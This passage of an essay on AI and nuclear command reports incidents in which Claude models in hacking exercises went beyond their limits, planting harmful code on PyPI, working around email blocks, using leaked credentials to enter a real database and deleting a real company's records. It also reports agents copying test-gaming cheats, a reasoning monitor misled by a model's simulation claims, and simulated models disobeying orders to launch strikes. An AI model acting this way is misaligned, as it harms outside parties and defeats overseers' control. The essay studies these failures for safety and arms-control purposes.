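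Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to plant harmful code on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried many providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before it found a free provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed its code, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One leaked its login details, and Mythos used them to enter the firm's live database.

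In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, and it deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that it was on the real internet. That may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

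In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this description was too generous. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas Mythos had clearly recognised about 1 per cent as real during the incident.

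Anthropic then replayed the moment just before Mythos committed to the attack, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. With or without those signs, Mythos went on acting outside the test in about 45 per cent of replays. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to the public internet stopped it from uploading the harmful code by its original route.

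Mythos also followed instructions less reliably as it worked. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when a message reminding it to stay within the test came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when the message came three steps earlier. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning ability did not prevent this.

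Mythos had good reasons to doubt that it was in an exercise, but it explained them away so that it could finish its task. Stanislav Petrov did roughly the reverse in 1983, when he doubted his instruments.

These incidents are much better evidence than the nuclear games of how an agent may behave, because the systems and the damage were real. But they cover only cases in which somebody had told the models to hack and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as serious.

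Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it has published the Mythos record and given METR, an outside organisation, access to its staff and records for an independent inquiry. A faulty connection cannot explain a separate case, because Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos internet access when the model took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

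### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a model working alone. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models.

The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the automatic tests was faulty, and no correct program could pass it. An agent could report the fault, submit correct work and fail, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed only to pass the faulty test. In the main experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 per cent after they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

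Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid thinks that an accepted cheat works as permission. The next agent can also learn from it how to pass a test it could not otherwise pass. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, which suggests that acceptance matters but that many agents will use a working trick regardless.

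Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent when the first agents copied it to 30 per cent three rounds later. When other agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. None of the agents in these networks cheated on the next problem. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

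The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in other researchers' experiments, an older Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so no company can assume its model will behave well. Vaid's own experiments used only programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating on a test is far from starting a war, but the results undermine the hope that many agents will check one another, because agents that would behave well separately can behave badly together.

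### A model and a human leader compared

The table compares an AI model with an erratic head of a nuclear state.

| | Erratic leader | AI model | Safer on this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Nobody can rehearse a real crisis with the leader | Developers can run thousands of trials and replay a failure | AI |
| Correction | Others can advise or remove the leader | The developer can retrain the model or switch it off | AI, while the developer controls it |
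| Health | Illness, drink and exhaustion are common | None of these | AI |
| Fear of retaliation | Most leaders want to survive | No known fear of death | Leader |
| Spread of a fault | One leader's faults stay with that leader | Every copy has the same faults | Leader |
| Power | Legal authority over an arsenal | Whatever access people give it or it manages to get | AI, for now |

Developers can put a model through the same crisis hundreds of times and change one detail each time, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This is a great advantage, because nobody can test a president that way. But rare failures are hard to rule out. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent, since such a model would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.997^1000). At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

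The trials also have to resemble the real situation. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how serious the problem was, because they never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Any set of tests will probably leave out some situation like this.

A developer can also correct a model far more directly than anyone can correct a president. In a simulation of the Mythos incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30 per cent. That is a large improvement, but 30 per cent is still far too high for an agent with access to anything important. Each new version is also a partly new decision-maker, so its predecessor's record is only a rough guide to how it will behave.

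A model compares worst with a human leader in how easily it can be deterred. Waltz expected even brutal rulers to be careful when their own power was at stake. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack it. Retaliation would threaten the people who run a model, so deterrence would depend on them to stop the model, and they might not be able to do so in time.

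Fear can also make a leader strike first. A model will not panic in the ordinary sense, but GPT-5.2 acted as if desperate when a deadline approached. Training may partly substitute for fear. Payne thinks training explains why GPT-5.2 stopped short of choosing all-out war even when it was about to lose, though in two games an accident then made that restraint useless.

The other serious disadvantage is that copies of a model share its faults, whereas Nixon's drinking in 1974 did not impair the leaders of Britain or China. Four runs of Opus 4.7 made the same mistake about one company, and a popular model may have millions of copies running. If two rival governments relied on the same model to interpret a crisis, both could misread it in the same way at the same time. The developer can quickly correct every copy it still controls, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model may never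 install the correction.

For now, the most important difference is power. An erratic president already commands an arsenal and officers trained to obey, while a model starts with the access that somebody gives it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. One closely watched model with limited access is therefore much less dangerous than an unstable leader of a nuclear state. This difference shrinks as companies and governments give agents more passwords, money and freedom to act, and agents can also find passwords themselves, as Mythos did.

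Oversight of an AI model can fail, as oversight of a president can. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, AI systems that look for dangerous behaviour, would have caught the incidents. Monitors that could block an action as it happened did so reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos case because it concluded from that reasoning that the events were a simulation.

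## What part should AI have in nuclear command?

AI should not decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and as far as outsiders know, no nuclear state lets it. But AI can still influence that decision, because a leader with a few minutes to respond to an attack depends on other people, and increasingly on software, to learn what is happening and what the options are. AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war will depend largely on whether those people can still tell when the software is wrong.

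### Where AI is already at work

Nuclear command involves six kinds of work. Crews watch for an attack, analysts judge what other countries are doing, and planners prepare strike options. In a crisis, advisers help the leader choose, the leader decides, and a communications network carries the order to the weapons. There is little public information about AI in this work, and most of it comes from the United States.

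Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American missile-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. It is not public whether AI now helps crews judge if an attack is real.

Analysts seem to use AI the most. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quoted this remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to the July assembly of Nobel laureates. The remark is vague, since the data could be anything from satellite pictures of missile bases to maintenance records.

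The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, which draws on contracts and commanders' statements, reports that the American military is bringing AI into systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch a missile, so that it can disable the missile first by hacking, sabotage or bombing. Planners call this "left of launch". This may be the most dangerous use of AI described so far. In 1983 Petrov could consider that radar had not confirmed the alarm, but nothing comparable can check a prediction that an enemy will launch tomorrow. If the United States attacks first, it may never learn whether the prediction was right.

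The Pentagon also used AI to help plan its recent operations in Iran, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). The Pentagon has not said whether AI helps write the nuclear strike options in the president's briefcase. Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to ordinary intelligence, planning and office work. The only use they name inside nuclear command is protecting its networks from hackers.

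The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) gives a more alarming account. It lists intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support among the nuclear-related tasks that AI is already entering, but its examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Both accounts could be right, because nuclear staff read the same intelligence reports and use much of the same software as the rest of the military. They could therefore come to depend on AI without anyone starting a nuclear AI programme.

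No government has disclosed that AI advises its leader on using nuclear weapons. Outsiders know much less about the other eight nuclear states than about the United States. Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that China and Russia are also racing to add AI to nuclear command, but neither publishes enough to show how far it has got. SIPRI finds that nuclear states have generally become more secretive in recent years.

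### The Soviet Perimeter system

The nearest precedent for putting a machine in the chain of command is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which contained no AI in the modern sense. The Soviet Union brought it into service in the mid-1980s because its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered a response.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), once somebody had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a more junior officer in a protected bunker. That officer could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

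Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether Perimeter could launch missiles without a human decision. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that it could. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said engineers had proposed an automatic version but the military had rejected it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, said a crew in the bunker had to make the final decision. Most Western accounts now follow Yarynich. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service. Russia has not explained how the present version works, so outsiders cannot rule out that it has become more automatic.

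Even in Yarynich's version, the officer in the bunker would have had little choice, though a government could truthfully say the system had a human in the loop. He would have been cut off from everyone, with sensor readings of nuclear explosions and orders for what to do next.

Yarynich nevertheless thought Perimeter made the world safer in one respect. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to launch at once. This is the best argument for automating part of retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin make a related case for an American version, arguing that newer weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave a president too little time to respond.

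Like the case for sole authority, this argument is much weaker for a country whose submarines would survive to retaliate. AI would also remove one of Perimeter's few advantages, which is that engineers could list the handful of conditions that triggered it and test each one. They could not do that with a model that had learned from data how to recognise an attack.

### Would an automatic threat be more frightening?

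The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not use the system to frighten anyone. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that another state might instead announce that a computer will launch its weapons if an opponent crosses a certain line.

Nixon tried to make a suicidal threat believable by seeming mad. A leader with an automatic system would not need to seem mad, because the system would carry out the threat regardless of retaliation unless somebody had programmed it to take retaliation into account. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window.

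Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. All respondents first read a vague version of the warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Members of the public then read one of two explicit threats to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country. In one version, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its sensors detected a NATO attack.

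Making the threat explicit had a large effect. In the first study, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for attacking the Russian troops anyway fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation had a less consistent effect.

| Respondents | Was the automatic threat more believable than Putin's? | Did it make people more willing to back down? | Did people think an accident was more likely? |
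|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | Yes; support for defying it was about 9 points lower | No clear difference |

Participants in the first study read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might have an override. The members of Parliament each read both explicit threats, in random order, because so few members took part.

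The politicians became more willing to back down when the threat was automatic, though they did not find it more believable. The second group found the automatic threat more believable but did not clearly become more willing to back down. These results do not fit neatly with Schwartz and Horowitz's theory that people back down because they believe the threat. Their August 2026 summary, that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, is therefore a little stronger than the evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their own estimates when a computer was involved, or thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

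The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, because in it British and American intelligence agencies had already confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this to its enemies, and prove that it could not secretly switch the system off. Enemies who suspected a hidden override would treat the threat much like any other.

Still, these results could encourage a leader who already wanted to try this, even if they are weak evidence. The danger would be greatest if two rivals did it, because neither gains anything by giving up the ability to back down if the other has done the same.

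### How a person can decide without being in control

Most governments and experts reject automatic launch, so the more likely danger is an AI that only informs people. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing systems could help cause a war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis.

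The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied one of these blind spots, which he calls psychic numbing. People feel strongly about a single victim, but the feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so one million deaths and two million feel almost the same. An AI program that ranks strike options by cost and effectiveness, with expected deaths as one figure among several, could make this numbing worse by making a terrible choice look routine.

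Scharre and Depp argued in 2024, before their 2026 update, that AI brought both opportunities and risks to nuclear command. The clearest opportunity is in warning of an attack. A system that combined data from many sensors might raise fewer false alarms, miss fewer real attacks, and recognise an attack sooner, giving a leader more time to think. AI programs could also search a country's own command networks for weaknesses before an enemy found them.

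Fewer false alarms do not automatically mean less danger, though. Let *f* be the number of serious false alarms a year and *a* the chance that people act on one by launching. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then roughly

*f* × *a*.

Suppose a country has ten serious false alarms in a century and its people would act on one in a hundred. The risk of acting on a false alarm is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 per cent a year. If AI cuts the false alarms to one a century and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 0.01 per cent. But after years with a machine that is almost never wrong, people may stop questioning it. If they would now act on one false alarm in five, the risk is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent a year, twice the risk without AI. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a better machine can leave a country less safe if its users trust it too much.

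Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias, and it has killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews' job was to supervise a largely automatic system, but a Pentagon advisory board found that the army had trained them to trust the software.

The danger is greater with nuclear weapons because there is so little experience to draw on in correcting the AI's mistakes. Nobody has data from a nuclear war, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for this work. A model trained only on routine military exercises may misinterpret an exercise held during a real confrontation.

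The Soviet Union had a similar problem with a much simpler program. In the early 1980s it used a computer model called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The program could not launch weapons, but it made the frightened leadership's suspicions look like calculated findings. Its biased results contributed to the scare of November 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

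A leader may also be unable to check what the AI reports. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, slides for a November 2025 conference, Lin (2025) asked what "in the loop" would mean if an American president were informed only by screens driven by GPT. The president would still make the decision, but could not see the sensor readings, would not have time to read the intelligence reports, and might have nobody in the room who had done either. Checking with a second AI model would help only if it did not share the first one's faults.

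Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, warns that leaders in authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate data in a crisis. AI might help by showing them bad news that officials are afraid to report for the sake of their careers. But those same officials could also choose what the program shows.

An enemy could also tamper with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which players had found a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Disconnecting a network from the internet does not fully protect it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant even though the plant's network was not connected to the internet.

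A person who approves a machine's recommendation is therefore a safeguard only if they can realistically refuse it. To do that, they need some time, some evidence from another source, and a reason to expect that the machine will sometimes be wrong. Petrov had a little of all three, but a president with six minutes to decide and a single screen showing a high-confidence recommendation might have none.

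### What governments have promised

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover warning and intelligence as well as the launch. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the American policy to Congress in 2025.

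In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement a valuable first step. But the statement covers less than the American pledge because it concerns only the decision. It is a sentence in the account of a meeting, with no definitions and no way to check whether either side complies.

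American law adds little. A defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision, but it sets no test that a system must pass. A 2023 bill from Senator Markey, Representative Lieu and others would have barred spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution, reports that a Biden-era declaration on responsible military use of AI remains in place but seems to get little attention.

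In the widest effort so far, Mexico proposed a United Nations General Assembly resolution demanding that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS (2026), an international affairs school in Singapore, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

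The United States and Russia voted against the resolution when a committee first considered it in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American vote is odd, because what the resolution demands resembles America's own policy. One difference is that the resolution would put outside pressure on a whole command system, whereas the United States can interpret its own pledge as it likes.

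Explaining Russia's vote, its delegate argued that nuclear states should discuss such sensitive matters mainly among themselves and as part of wider talks on strategic stability (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). He also called the resolution premature because countries do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so they could interpret any promise differently.

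Russia has a point about definitions. Kimball also says that the human-in-the-loop principle has no agreed definition, rules or means of holding anyone to account. But he concludes that the nuclear states should start talks on what the principle requires, while Russia used the lack of agreed definitions as a reason to oppose the resolution.

A separate resolution on military AI in general passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed. It led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The meeting was an informal exchange of views, so it could not bind anyone.

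### How anyone could check

A promise of human control is easier to check if it says what people must be able to do at each stage. Lin asks whether the promise covers only the launch decision, or also the assessment of early warning and recommendations about targets. It should cover all three, but one rule would not suit them all. The table suggests one way to divide the work.

| Work | A reasonable role for AI | What people must be able to do |
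|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sort signals and flag unusual ones | See the original readings from at least two kinds of sensor |
| Intelligence | Search, translate and summarise | Trace each important claim to its source |
| Planning | Look for mistakes in plans during peacetime | Review and approve every option before a crisis |
| Advice | Raise objections that advisers may have missed | Hear from someone who has examined the evidence without AI |
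| Decision | None | Wait, or refuse |
| Transmission | Detect faults and hacking | Authenticate and send every order themselves |

A government could also measure whether its people are really in control. During exercises, officers could feed false alarms into the warning system without telling the crews, and count how often the crews reject them. This would give an estimate of *a*, the chance that people act on a false alarm. Even if crews rejected all of 60 planted alarms, the true rate could still be almost 5 per cent, so the exercises would have to be frequent. They would also have to include alarms that the AI reported with great confidence, since people are most likely to believe those. An exercise can't reproduce the fear of a real attack, but a crew that accepts the AI's mistakes in a drill is unlikely to do better in a war.

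The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular independent examinations of how its weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can adequately test a system and that it will then behave as designed. It also points out that most people who build frontier models and most nuclear officers don't understand each other's field, so a review team would need both.

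Checking another country's promise is much harder, because no state will let a rival inspect the software that protects its deterrent. Chatham House suggests that leaders who can't agree on a joint statement could each declare that they will not use AI in launch decisions. Such declarations would be worth having but no easier to verify. Kimball proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI from taking any action that leads towards nuclear use. Experts could compare firebreak designs without revealing the systems around them.

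Kimball, like Perry and Collina, wants states to stop preparing to launch on short notice. The change would be partly visible to rivals, who could watch for signs that a government had taken its missiles off alert. It would also give that government's leader longer to question a machine's warning. The extra time may do more for human control than any rule about AI, because a leader can check far more in a day than in five minutes.

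Russia and the United States have also cooperated before over unreliable software. In December 1999 Russian officers joined Americans at a base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data together, because both governments feared that the date change to 2000 would make computers fail and produce a false alarm. Neither side had to show the other its code. A permanent centre of this kind, with Chinese officers as well, would let each country ask the others about an alarm before its leader had to rely on it.
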